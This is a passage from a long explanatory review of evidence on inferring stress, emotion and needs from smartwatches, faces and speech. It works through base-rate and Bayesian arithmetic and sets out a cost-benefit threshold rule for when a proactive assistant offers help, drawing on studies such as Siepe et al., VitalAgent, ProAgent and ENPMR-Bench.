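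That is encouraging for consumer watches, but the students were doing mental arithmetic, the task the tool had been trained to recognise. When Amin and colleagues included the noises and the ice water, the Garmin's median dropped to 0.748.

### Predicting the average

High scores from different studies are hard to compare. Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025), in *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, illustrate this with two influential early experiments, each on a single volunteer. Picard's group built a model that correctly identified, 81% of the time, which of eight emotions the volunteer was trying to feel. A later model by Haag and colleagues scored 90% for valence and 97% for arousal. These higher scores don't necessarily show progress, because the later model predicted how other people had rated the photographs the volunteer saw, and any answer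 within the range of their ratings counted as correct.

Coles and colleagues therefore ran a competition in which every team faced the same test. Twelve teams received data from 30 people who had watched eight videos of two to three minutes, two each meant to evoke fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. The viewers used a joystick to report continuously how pleasant and how activated they felt, on nine-point scales, while sensors recorded their heart activity, pulse, skin conductance, breathing, skin temperature and the activity of three muscles, including those used to smile and frown. The teams could use any method to predict the joystick reports from the body signals.

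The organisers compared each team's results with two simple baselines. One guessed at random, and the other always predicted the average rating from the training data, without using physiological signals. The organisers also split the data in four ways, because an assistant might have to make predictions for a new person, a new emotion, a new situation or the next few minutes.

| What the models had to predict | Teams out of 12 that beat the average |
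|---|---|
| People absent from the training data | 7 |
| The later part of each video | 7 |
| An emotion absent from the training data | 5 |
| A different video meant to cause the same emotion | 3 |

Every team beat random guessing in every test. Only 22 of the 48 results (46%) were more accurate than predicting the average for everyone, which requires no sensor data.

The bottom row is the most worrying for an everyday assistant, because its user will rarely meet the same situation twice. When the video changed but the intended emotion stayed the same, nine of the twelve teams did no better than a constant guess. But the organisers advise against drawing general conclusions from any single row, because the teams differed in what they found difficult. One team did better with new people than with later moments, and another showed the reverse. Researchers who had tested only one of those two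 models might have reached opposite conclusions about whether emotion looks the same in everybody's body, depending on which model they used.

A model can beat the average without using the physiological data. Coles and colleagues took three of the most promising models and replaced the physiological data in the test with random noise. Accuracy fell in all but one comparison, so the models nearly always made some use of the signals. But real physiology improved the predictions by at most 0.33 points on the nine-point scale. Even this may overstate the benefit, because noise can cause errors that a model wouldn't make with no signal at all.

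These were careful recordings of people sitting still, with more sensors than any watch has. But the models had a difficult task. Tracking small changes in pleasantness from moment to moment is harder than telling whether someone is doing arithmetic or resting, and a high score on the easier task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the harder one.

### Three months with a watch

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter controls when people are stressed, so researchers usually compare a device's readings with what the wearer reports. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones, a method called ecological momentary assessment. The students rated how far they agreed with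 "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" on a scale from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept.

The watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement. It also gives a "body battery" score, Garmin's estimate of the wearer's remaining energy. The researchers averaged each score over the half hour around a survey. They checked whether a student's score was higher than usual when she felt more stressed than usual, which is the comparison an assistant with one user would have to make.

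| | Students | Standardised effect | What went with one extra point on the student's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 709 | 0.26 | About 20 more minutes of recorded sleep |
| Tiredness | 781 | −0.082 | 1.55 points less body battery |
| Stress | 730 | 0.026 | 0.49 points more on the stress score |

The standardised effect is how many standard deviations the watch's figure changes when the student's rating changes by one standard deviation. It works much like a correlation, so 0 means no relationship. Tiredness has a minus sign because a tired student should have a lower battery reading.

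On average, the score barely changed with how stressed students felt. A student who went from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed, the full width of the scale, would on average have gained about 3 points out of 100. Going from morning to midday added almost 19 points, regardless of how stressed the student felt. The relationship varied between students, and the estimated spread implies that for roughly a third of them the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed. Siepe and colleagues repeated the analysis with shorter and longer windows, placed before, around and after each survey. The estimate stayed between 0.17 and 0.67 of a point in all 15 versions.

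Sleep did much better, although the comparison wasn't quite like for like, because the watch estimated how long the students slept and the students rated how well they slept. This difference can matter. In *Associations between wearables vital parameters and self-perceived mood*, Lutz, Veltmann and colleagues (2025) gave Apple Watches to 53 adolescents and young adults for two weeks and analysed the data from 49 of them. Participants' mood each day had no detectable relationship with how long the watch recorded them as sleeping, but it was related to how well they thought they had slept. Knowing how long a user slept is therefore useful to an assistant, but it still has to find out how the user feels.

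### A bad measure, or a measure of something else?

Siepe and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for the lack of agreement between the watch's stress readings and the students' own reports. The measurements may be poor, or the readings and reports may measure different things.

Both the stress scores and the survey had several weaknesses. The stress formula comes from Firstbeat Technologies, which hasn't published enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. When the researchers plotted the raw scores, they found suspiciously many at exactly 25, the highest value that Garmin counts as rest. They speculate that the formula holds scores down to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. The survey used only one question to measure a complicated experience, and the students' average rating was only 2.4 out of 7, which left little stress to detect. The study had also excluded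 applicants with moderate or severe depression.

The Vivosmart 4 is also an old watch. Other researchers had published results from it by 2022, and the company paper describing the stress analysis dates from 2014. A newer sensor or formula might do better. Siepe and colleagues saw no sign that their watches wore out during two years of data collection, so wear is a less likely cause.

The other explanation is that even a perfectly accurate watch would give stress scores that differ from what wearers report. Heart rate rises and heart rate variability falls with excitement as well as dread. Siepe and colleagues mention a study of the same watch model in which stress scores rose after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. Their bodies were under strain in one sense, so a high score and a wearer's report of feeling fine were both correct.

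Later work on the same score favours this second explanation, though the formula also seems partly at fault. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people wear a Vivosmart 4 and a chest strap in a laboratory. The Garmin score differed between stressful tasks and rest, and it followed the heart rate and RMSSD from the strap, so it does reflect real changes in the body. But it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate alone predicted this better, which suggests that the formula loses some of the information in its inputs.

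*Are you stressed or just excited?*, a preprint on 95 students who wore Garmin devices for 28 days, reports that the devices' stress score was associated with positive emotions of high and moderate intensity and was lower when students felt calm or relaxed. The score had no association with negative emotions. On those results, a high score would be better evidence of positive emotion than of negative emotion, and the preprint calls the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading.

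Siepe and colleagues point out that a measurement that disagrees with self-report could still contain information that self-report lacks, and could help predict how someone's health develops. Researchers can test this against people's later health, but the possibility doesn't justify a message telling the wearer that she is stressed now.

### What a face can show

Pulse does not show whether a feeling is good or bad, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) is the standard critique of the hope that faces do. In it, five scientists with different views of emotion examined the belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a recognisable facial expression. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*.

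Software that looks for scowls will miss a lot of anger unless angry people scowl most of the time, and it will raise false alarms unless people rarely scowl when they aren't angry. Barrett and colleagues call these requirements reliability and specificity. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would produce, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, and they sometimes smile when they are furious. Barrett and colleagues add that researchers have done too little to measure the effects of culture and context.

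Few scientists claim that an emotion always produces the same facial expression. Barrett and colleagues describe two views of why expressions vary. In the basic-emotion tradition, anger has a typical expression, which manners, self-control and local custom then modify. Others regard the variation as part of the emotion itself, since someone who is angry with her boss may achieve more by smiling than by scowling. Better software might recover a typical expression if one exists, but otherwise it would need information about the situation, such as who the person is angry with.

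In *Mapping the Passions*, a reply in the same journal, Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) argue that the preoccupation with six emotions is the problem, and call for a much more detailed account of what people feel and show. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the reply, most scientists agree that facial expressions are meaningful even without a one-to-one match between faces and emotions. Cowen and colleagues suggest also measuring the voice, body and head movements, which would help to identify expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

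A large experiment in North America, Europe and Japan has since given that side some support. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used a neural network to analyse 45,231 videos of people's reactions, and described 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This is evidence that faces carry more information than the old six categories allow. It doesn't show how often software would be right about one person in one video, because a difference that is clear in an average of thousands can be too small to be useful in a single case.

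Professional actors provide a more direct test because they are trying to be understood. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise appeared with even moderate reliability and specificity. Sadness and anger, probably the most useful states for an assistant to detect, did not reach that level. Viewers also judged the same photographs differently when they could read the scenario.

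An assistant that can see only its user's face through a laptop camera is poorly placed to judge how she feels. It could judge better if it knew, for example, that she had just opened an email from her landlord.

### Speech, and models that combine signals

Models that take in sound, pictures and text together ought to benefit from this kind of context, but they are hard to test because someone has to supply the correct answers. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main collections of emotional speech. Some contain acted conversations or songs. One has television dialogue, another has reactions that researchers induced with scripted scenarios, and others have podcasts or people giving opinions to a camera, which annotators label afterwards. A high score on any of them shows that a model agrees with a script,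 a scenario or a listener's judgment, which may differ from what the speaker felt.

The collections also differ in how well the words alone predict the emotion label, and researchers have rarely measured this. If the clips labelled "sad" are mostly about funerals, a model can score well without using tone of voice. It will then fail on sentences where an assistant most needs tone, such as "I'm fine" said flatly.

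Some evidence suggests that current models rely on words. *EmotionHallucer* (2025) tested a range of language models and multimodal models for emotional "hallucinations", or confident but false statements about emotion. Accuracy was highest on written questions about emotion in general. It fell when the models had to perceive emotion in a text, fell again with images, and fell further with audio and video. The paper suggests this is likely because developers train these models mostly on text and because good emotional labels for the other formats are scarce. The tested models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap, but the shortage of good labels is harder to fix by building a larger model.

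Matching people's own reports is a harder test for the software. *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) cites a workplace study in which face-reading software agreed with people's own reports less than 60% of the time. Howell and colleagues built a web form for use in daily life. Participants photographed their face and wrote down how they felt before learning which emotion Morphcast, a commercial product, had assigned to them. The order matters because seeing a reading can change what people report. After about a week, participants described cases in which the software repeatedly made the same mistake about them. If the software classifies someone's resting face as sad, for example, it will make that error every day. Repeated errors like this are worse for a personal assistant than scattered ones because they don't average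 out over time.

### Whose readings go wrong more often

Errors of this kind can also differ between groups of people. Howell and colleagues collect several audits of software that analyses faces. One found that it classified Black faces as angrier than white faces. Another found that it performed worse for people over 34 and had more trouble with movements around the eyes when people wore glasses. The results are mixed. Software recognised some parts of facial expressions more easily on Black faces, and in a separate audit women, African Americans and people over 40 scored higher on measures of smiling. Higher smiling scores could also be a problem if they mean that the software misses distress. Because the products differ, a clean audit of one doesn't show that another is unbiased.

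Culture also affects how people judge emotion, and therefore the labels that software learns from. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who live by hunting and gathering. The studies found little evidence that emotion recognition is universal, although researchers had long claimed that people everywhere recognise certain expressions because humans evolved in hunter-gatherer societies. The results fit the idea that people learn from their own culture what a facial movement means. If so, a model trained on the judgements of annotators in one country learns that country's way of interpreting faces and applies it to everybody.

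There is less to report for wearables. Siepe and colleagues found no meaningful difference by age, gender or symptoms of depression in how well watch readings agreed with students' own reports. Agreement did differ between groups who took part at different times of year. In the two summer groups, the watch agreed less well with reported stress and better with reported sleep and tiredness, and the researchers can only guess at the cause. Their sample was 81% women with an average age of 22.5, so the finding about age covers mostly young adults. Rosenbach and colleagues found that sex and a person's usual heart-rate variability both influenced how the body responded to mental stress, which is another reason to compare each person's readings with their own baseline.

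Siepe and colleagues didn't test for differences by skin tone, which can affect optical pulse sensors, or by neurodivergence, which includes conditions such as autism and ADHD. Jodie, the autistic woman in Picard's memoir, calmed down by pacing, which an onlooker took for a sign of distress. A model trained on other people's movements could easily make the same mistake. An average over mostly neurotypical users can't show how often this happens.

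### How many alerts are right

Suppose a developer overcomes all these problems and builds a detector that is 80% accurate for everyone, about as good as the best result for new people in WESAD. It detects 80% of stressful moments (its sensitivity) and correctly gives no alert in 80% of the others (its specificity). Suppose also that the user is stressed in 5% of moments and the assistant checks 100 times.

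In 5 of those checks she is stressed, and the assistant notices 4. In the other 95 she isn't, and it raises a false alarm in 20% of them, which is 19. That makes 23 alerts, of which 4 are correct:

4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

Although the detector really is 80% accurate, five out of six of its alerts are wrong. An assistant that never raised an alert would be 95% accurate, since it would be wrong only in the 5 stressful checks out of 100. The base-rate problem is the same as in the example of the woman who needed rest, but it is worse here because the false-alarm rate is twice as high.

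Laboratory results don't show this problem because stress is common in laboratory sessions. When Amin and colleagues compared rest with all three tasks, they had ten minutes of rest and twelve of stress, so stress made up about 55% of the time. The same 80% detector would be right in about 83% of its alerts there, only because stress is more common. AUROC doesn't account for how common stress is, so a watch with a median AUROC of 0.968 in the laboratory could still send mostly false alarms at home.

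A detector that checks for stress more often produces more false alerts. Garmin's watch updates its stress score every three minutes, or 320 times in a 16-hour day. At that rate, the imaginary detector would produce about 13 correct alerts and 61 false ones a day, and users would probably turn it off.

A developer can reduce false alerts by making the detector's threshold stricter. For half the alerts to be correct with sensitivity still at 80%, specificity would have to rise to about 96%. But stricter thresholds normally reduce sensitivity, so the assistant would miss more of the moments it is meant to detect.

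Another option is to wait for two positive checks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would raise the share of correct alerts from 17% to 46%, but lower the share of stressful moments that the assistant catches from 80% to 64%. Errors three minutes apart are seldom independent, however, because a warm room, or a wearer warm from climbing the stairs, will usually still be warm at the next check.

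The assistant can also make more of its alerts correct by checking only when stress is more likely. Suppose it uses the user's calendar to check only on evenings after a long day at work, and she is stressed on 30% of those evenings. Then 100 checks produce 24 correct alerts and 14 false ones, so 63% of the alerts are correct without any improvement to the sensor. A correct alert still means only that the user was stressed. Whether she wanted help at that moment is a separate prediction with its own errors.

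## How an assistant gets from a state to a need

An assistant can correctly infer from a smartwatch that a user is distressed and still offer useless help, because distressed people need different things. If the user is waiting for a scan result, she may need information. If she has just argued with her sister, she may need company, and if her boiler has broken, she needs a plumber. She may also need an hour alone. Her pulse could be 88 beats per minute in any of these cases.

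Ferreira's theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an assistant that picks up three signals in a short interval: a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user hasn't moved for hours. The work warning should come first. But if the messages had said that one of the children was hurt and on the way to hospital, they should have come first. Ferreira argues that the order depends on what the user cares about and what she has authorised the assistant to look after, not on the signals alone. Besides helping or not helping, the assistant can ask, wait, or keep watching.

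### Updating on a fast pulse

Bayes' rule is a standard way to set out this reasoning. The assistant starts with a prior for each possible explanation, which is its probability before the signal arrived. It multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing this signal if that explanation is true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to get the posteriors, the updated probabilities.

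posterior = (prior × likelihood) / total of all the (prior × likelihood) products

Suppose the watch detects high arousal, and the only possible explanations are exertion, excitement and distress. With invented figures, the calculation runs:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of high arousal | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exertion | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Excitement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
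| Distress | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.82, and the posteriors add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The high-arousal signal from the watch barely changes the probabilities, because all three explanations predict a fast pulse about equally well. The probability of distress, for example, falls from 20% to 19.5%.

Now suppose her calendar shows a performance review at a quarter past five. That entry might change the priors to 0.7 for distress, 0.2 for excitement and 0.1 for exertion. With the same pulse and likelihoods, the products are 0.56, 0.14 and 0.09, and the probability of distress is 71%. An entry for a squash match would have lowered that probability.

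A better sensor would help less than the calendar does. If the watch detected arousal perfectly, and all three explanations always produced it, every likelihood would be 1 and the posteriors would equal the priors, so the probability of distress would return to 20%. A motion sensor that ruled out exertion completely would raise that probability to 43%, still below excitement. Getting from 20% to 71% without the calendar would take a signal nearly ten times as likely when she is distressed as when she isn't. A positive result from the imaginary detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity is only four times as likely.

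The calendar can also mislead. The review may have moved to Thursday or ended with a promotion. An assistant that has seen only two of her reviews has little basis for a prior of 0.7, and a confident but wrong prior distorts the inference as much as a bad sensor does.

### The second guess

The assistant then has to estimate what she needs from her state. Suppose that when she is distressed, she needs solitude 40% of the time, company 25%, a solution 20% and information 15%. Even if the assistant were certain she was distressed, its best guess, solitude, would be right only 40% of the time. A better watch would not change that figure. To guess better, the assistant would have to know what has helped her before, what the distress is about, or what she says she needs.

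Errors in the two steps compound. An assistant that reads the state correctly 80% of the time, and picks the right need in 60% of those cases, gets both right 48% of the time:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The 60% covers only the cases where the state was right, so the calculation doesn't assume that the errors are independent. The assistant will sometimes find the right need by luck after misreading the state. If that happened in a quarter of the misreadings, it would add 5 percentage points.

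Reading the state perfectly would raise overall accuracy from 48% to 60%. Keeping the same sensor but improving the accuracy of inferring the need from the state from 60% to 80% would raise overall accuracy to 64%, so a developer with these error rates should probably work on that step first.

### When the state nearly settles the need

For some medical conditions the second step is easy. Someone with undiagnosed atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, needs medical attention whatever else is happening. *VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for this kind of problem. A language model receives a question such as "Is there AF right now?", chooses among 29 tools that analyse heart recordings or look up medical information, and writes an answer from their results. The model never handles the raw recording.

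VitalAgent answered 86% of questions about the current moment correctly, against 54.5% for the best rival system. On questions about a longer period, it scored 56% against 30%. Zhu and colleagues caution that the systems had different tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of letting a language model choose among tools. The largest group of errors came from questions about stress over time, because VitalAgent has no tool for inferring stress.

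The assistant can also raise an alert without a question, but deciding whether to do so is separate from recognising the need, even when the need is obvious. One detector that Zhu and colleagues tested recognised 99.8% of the ten-second windows with atrial fibrillation, yet the alert system built on it gave no alert in 35 of 47 episodes. Adding simple heartbeat rules did not change that number. Then adding a language model to assess urgency reduced the episodes without an alert to 32, but false alerts rose from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour, and Zhu and colleagues found no clear net benefit.

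VitalAgent therefore provides little evidence of how well an assistant can infer needs, because its designers fixed the need in advance, which they couldn't do for an assistant meant for ordinary working life.

### Assistants that respond to how someone is doing

*AwareLLM* (2026) describes an assistant for office workers that combines heart activity, pupil size, gaze and posture with video from the wearer's point of view. A language model interprets these inputs together with patterns in the wearer's behaviour over time, then offers help suited to their current state. In a study with 20 participants, people performed better on several tasks than with a standard language-model assistant, and reported less mental demand and fatigue. They also described the help as timely and relevant.

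Those results are promising, but they measure whether people did better, not whether the assistant identified what they needed. A tired worker might benefit from any interruption that made her look up from the screen. The comparison also changed several things at once. AwareLLM had cameras and an eye tracker and could start a conversation, so the gains can't be credited to the heart sensor.

UbiMyTherapist, from the University of Ottawa, is designed to provide emotional support. It is meant to estimate how someone feels from heart-rate variability, tone of voice and written text, and combine the estimate with their medical and psychological history in a profile the researchers call a digital twin. The Next Web's *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* describes a reactive mode, which answers when the user gets in touch, and a proactive mode, which is meant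 to detect distress and contact the user first. The researchers tested only the reactive mode, with 24 participants, and licensed therapists judged whether its approach was sound. Live interventions triggered by a smartwatch are still planned, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*.

The thesis *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* compares four systems: the language model GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with better instructions, GPT-4o with a library of reference material, and the full digital twin. Participants found the conversation more empathetic, personal and therapist-like when the system combined reference material with the user's context and emotional history. No version had the user's history without the emotion estimates, so it is unclear which of the two participants were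 responding to. An empathetic reply can also miss the user's need, for example by offering sympathy to someone who wanted a phone number.

### Asking people when they wanted help

*ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored an assistant on identifying the need itself. The assistant runs on smart glasses and a phone and uses video, sound, movement and location, but no heart or skin signals. It also has short statements of the wearer's preferences, such as "I am price-sensitive". A model that processes images and text describes the scene, then decides whether the wearer would want help. If not, the assistant stays silent. If so, it looks up something concrete, such as the next train or the online price of the headphones in front of the wearer.

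Yang and colleagues tested ProAgent on 92 hours of daily life that 20 people recorded across five cities. The participants watched their own recordings and marked each period when they would have accepted help, noting what kind. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within one of those periods, which lasted 2.8 minutes on average. ProAgent was up to 27.7% more accurate than the alternatives. In a separate questionnaire, 85% of the same participants were satisfied with it and willing to use it daily.

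Many mistakes came from preferences the assistant hadn't learned. It offered price comparisons to someone who wanted them only for expensive goods, and bus times at stops the wearer didn't use. When it inferred new preferences from spoken feedback, false detections fell by 5.8%.

One weakness of testing for need by having people mark a recording is that they can mark only the needs they notice. Yang and colleagues give the example of a participant who doesn't mark a reminder to get up and move as necessary but accepts it after seeing the assistant suggest it. She may have overlooked a need, or she may have accepted because a sensible suggestion is hard to turn down. Researchers can't tell which from her marks, and this matters because overlooked needs are the strongest reason for building such an assistant.

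### A list of emotional needs

Another approach is to give the assistant a fixed list of needs to choose from. *ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes its list from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who ranked human needs from food and rest up to fulfilling one's potential. The benchmark uses four of his categories, which are physiological needs, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation. It leaves out safety, which Maslow placed just above physiological needs, so a user who is frightened after finding a lump has no obvious category.

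Each test is a short, artificial conversation in Chinese with a user who is unhappy but doesn't say what would help. The model must choose one memory from the user's past and mention it in a supportive reply. With help from human experts, Fu and colleagues specified which kind of memory suits each need. For instance, a lonely user should hear about a relationship, and a user who has lost their sense of purpose should hear about a goal, a strength or a past success.

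In one conversation, a designer called Lin Xiao felt that nobody at a charity event understood his photographs. The benchmark classifies this as a need for belonging. Gemini 2.5 Flash praised his talent for turning scrap into masterpieces. When the researchers supplied the intended memory, the model reminded him of a professor who appreciates his work and suggested that he talk to the professor.

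Four language models chose the right kind of memory in 49 to 53% of cases, and in 58 to 59% when told to reason step by step. All four got their lowest empathy scores on the need for belonging, where they tended to remind lonely users of their achievements. These models all have successors, which may do better.

The score measures need inference only indirectly, because a model could infer loneliness correctly and still choose a poor memory, or choose a good one for the wrong reason. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules come from theory and expert judgement, not from evidence of what works best in practice. Lin Xiao is fictional, so there is no way to check whether he would have preferred the praise.

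### Motives from days of behaviour

An assistant can also try to infer what someone needs from their behavior over several days. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has a chatbot do her homework. An assistant that looks only at the task will do the homework faster, even though she took the course to learn the subject.

One system takes screenshots of the user's computer, and a model turns them into observations about what the user did. Another model identifies observations that repeat or conflict and generates a motive that would explain them, first for each day and then across days. The same observation can support several motives. For example, juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment in someone who has just volunteered for more work, but procrastination in someone who has urgent tasks unfinished. Similarly, a calendar entry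 can change how an assistant interprets a fast pulse.

Nine people rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to +3. They rated the motives inferred from their screens as much more revealing than an existing system's factual statements (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. People often see themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Showing participants some motives inferred from another person's screen would test whether this affected the ratings.

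Twelve other people rated actions that an assistant proposed for their own tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, while actions based only on facts about the task scored 3.84. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness, so a study that asked only about usefulness would have found no difference between them. This is a good reason to score how well an action addresses needs separately from its immediate usefulness.

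The method also made mistakes that are hard to detect from the data alone. The software inferred that the time one participant spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He briefly wondered whether he cooked too much, then agreed that the tension existed but not that it was bad for him. Another participant felt that several statements described her only during spring break, when the software observed her. Zhao and colleagues name paternalism as a risk here and want users to be able to correct what the system infers. The cooking example shows why, because the system's observations were right but its judgement about what he needed was wrong.

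### What bodily signals add to context

The tests so far measured different things, and the ones that asked people directly about their needs had no heart or skin sensors.

| System | Heart or skin signals in the test | Compared with | What the test scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitalAgent | Electrical and optical heart recordings | Three language-model health systems for questions; simpler detectors for alerts | Correct answers and alerts |
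| AwareLLM | Heart activity | A standard language-model assistant | Task performance, fatigue and mental demand |
| UbiMyTherapist | No live response to a watch | Three simpler versions using GPT-4o | Empathy, personalisation and overall experience |
| ProAgent | None | Five assistants built on language or vision models | Participants' own record of when they wanted help; satisfaction separately |
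| ENPMR-Bench | None | Four language models, with and without the intended memory | Kind of memory chosen; empathy separately |
| Behavior Latticing | None | An assistant with facts about the task only | Fit to underlying needs; usefulness separately |

None of these results shows what happens when an assistant that already has the user's context gains or loses a body signal. Researchers could test this with an ablation, in which they remove one input and measure how much worse the system performs. Yang and colleagues ran ablations on ProAgent's context, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the assistant's offers that were correct with the share of needs it caught. F1 fell by 15.1% without the wearer's stated preferences and by 21.2% without the record of recent events and offers. Context therefore matters, but ProAgent had no pulse sensor, so the test can't show whether pulse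 data would have mattered too.

Some of the closest evidence comes from therapy. In *Towards AI-Assisted Psychotherapy*, Haydarov, Mohamed and colleagues collected 1,441 videos of therapy sessions and gave a language model the dialogue along with facial and vocal cues. The cues improved its responses, especially when the model was told about mismatches between them, such as a cheerful face with a strained voice. This suggests that nonverbal signals can add something to words. But the words of a therapy session are only part of a person's context, and a result for faces and voices may not hold for a pulse. The researchers also found that language models used as judges disagreed with experts, so studies that rely on such judges warrant caution.

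Evidence on raw body signals is less encouraging. In *Exploration of LLMs, EEG, and behavioral data to measure and support attention* (2024), language models that received numerical features of brain activity couldn't reliably estimate people's states and did worse than conventional classifiers. Those language models are old now, but even the purpose-built models in the competition run by Coles and colleagues gained little from real physiological data.

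The argument for still using bodily signals is that context only describes what usually happens. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a profile written before a conversation captures differences between people, whereas heart rate and pupil size can track changes in one person during it. From the woman's calendar alone, an assistant would estimate a 70% chance of distress after any performance review, including one that went well.

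Now suppose the user is either distressed or calm, and the assistant uses the 80% detector. A positive result raises the probability of distress from 70% to 90%, which probably wouldn't change what the assistant does. A negative result lowers it to 37%, which might stop the assistant from consoling someone who is fine. On these figures, the sensor helps most when it contradicts the calendar. It would help less in daily life if the weak association between Garmin's stress score and students' own ratings is typical.

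Gaze is a more promising signal because it shows what the user is looking at. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes glasses that film the scene and track the wearer's eyes. The software marks the point of gaze with a red dot on the image, adds a close-up of that area, and passes both to a language model. If the wearer has read one clause of a contract four times, she may well need help with that clause. A racing pulse would suggest that something was wrong, without showing what. AwareLLM also tracks gaze, so some of its benefit may come from gaze tracking.

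Body signals may also be better at showing when to help than what to offer. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports that 32 people accepted help more often and worked more accurately when the system used skin conductance and mouse movements to decide when to offer it. This result alone doesn't show how much each signal contributed.

A direct test would give the same people four versions of one assistant: with context, with body signals, with both, and with neither. Participants would record what they needed before seeing any suggestion, so the suggestion couldn't influence their answer. Researchers could then rerun the version with both, replacing each person's body signals with their signals from a different day. If it did just as well, the original signals weren't adding any information specific to that day.

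## How an assistant decides when to offer help

An assistant that estimates a 30% chance that its user needs a break still has to decide whether to suggest one. The decision depends partly on how much harm an unneeded suggestion would do. A small icon on her watch face would do almost none, while a loud buzz during a job interview could do a lot.

### The threshold rule

Call the probability that she needs the help p. Let B be how much better off she is when she gets help she needs, and C how much worse off she is when the assistant interrupts her for nothing. Silence leaves things as they are, so it scores zero. An offer gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, which makes its expected value:

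pB − (1 − p)C

The offer is worth making when this is more than zero:

pB > (1 − p)C

pB + pC > C

p > C / (B + C)

If needed help does four times as much good as an unneeded interruption does harm, B is 4, C is 1 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At a 30% chance of need, the expected value of an offer is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so the assistant should make it. At 10%, the expected value is −0.5, so it should stay quiet.

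Only the ratio of B to C matters, and the same help can have very different thresholds at different moments. With invented costs:

| Situation | B | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has just opened the assistant, which adds one question to its reply | 4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Her watch buzzes while she works at her desk | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Her watch buzzes while she presents to clients | 4 | 4 | 50% |

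The first row applies to the woman who asks her watch for a hard training plan. She is already looking at the screen, so asking "How did you sleep?" takes her only a few seconds and is worth doing even if she probably slept well.

The rule uses the probability that she needs this particular help, which is lower than the probability that she is stressed. The imaginary 80% detector was right in 17% of its alerts when stress was rare, and in 63% when a calendar limited it to evenings after long days at work. Suppose the assistant offers a breathing exercise that would help 40% of stressed users and nobody else. The chance that she needs the exercise is about 7% in the first case and 25% in the second, and only the second is above 20%.

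The rule treats every interruption as equally disruptive, but the tenth buzz of the day is probably more annoying than the first. At some point she will turn off notifications and lose the useful offers as well. A developer could allow for this by raising C after each offer, which raises the threshold as the day goes on.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

A low threshold catches more needs because the assistant also offers help when it is unsure. Suppose it sorts 100 evenings by the chance that the user needs help: 10 evenings at 70%, 20 at 30%, 20 at 15% and 50 at 4%. If those estimates are accurate, the user needs help on 18 evenings.

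| Offer help when the chance is above | Offers | Needs met | False alarms | Misses | Total value (B = 4, C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 25 |
| 20% | 30 | 13 | 17 | 5 | 35 |
| 10% | 50 | 16 | 34 | 2 | 30 |
| 0% | 100 | 18 | 82 | 0 | −10 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% meets six more needs and adds 14 false alarms. With each met need worth 4 points and each false alarm subtracting 1, the user gains 24 points and loses 14. Lowering it again to 10% meets only three more needs and adds another 17 false alarms, so she gains 12 points and loses 17.

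Even at the best threshold, 17 of the 30 offers are unneeded, so a well-tuned assistant can look usually wrong. A developer who judged it by accuracy would choose the 50% threshold, which results in 14 errors instead of 22. But accuracy gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, which is right only when B equals C.

No sensor measures B or C, and users would struggle to put numbers on them. A developer can instead start with a guess and let the assistant adjust the threshold based on how people respond.

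### A threshold that moves

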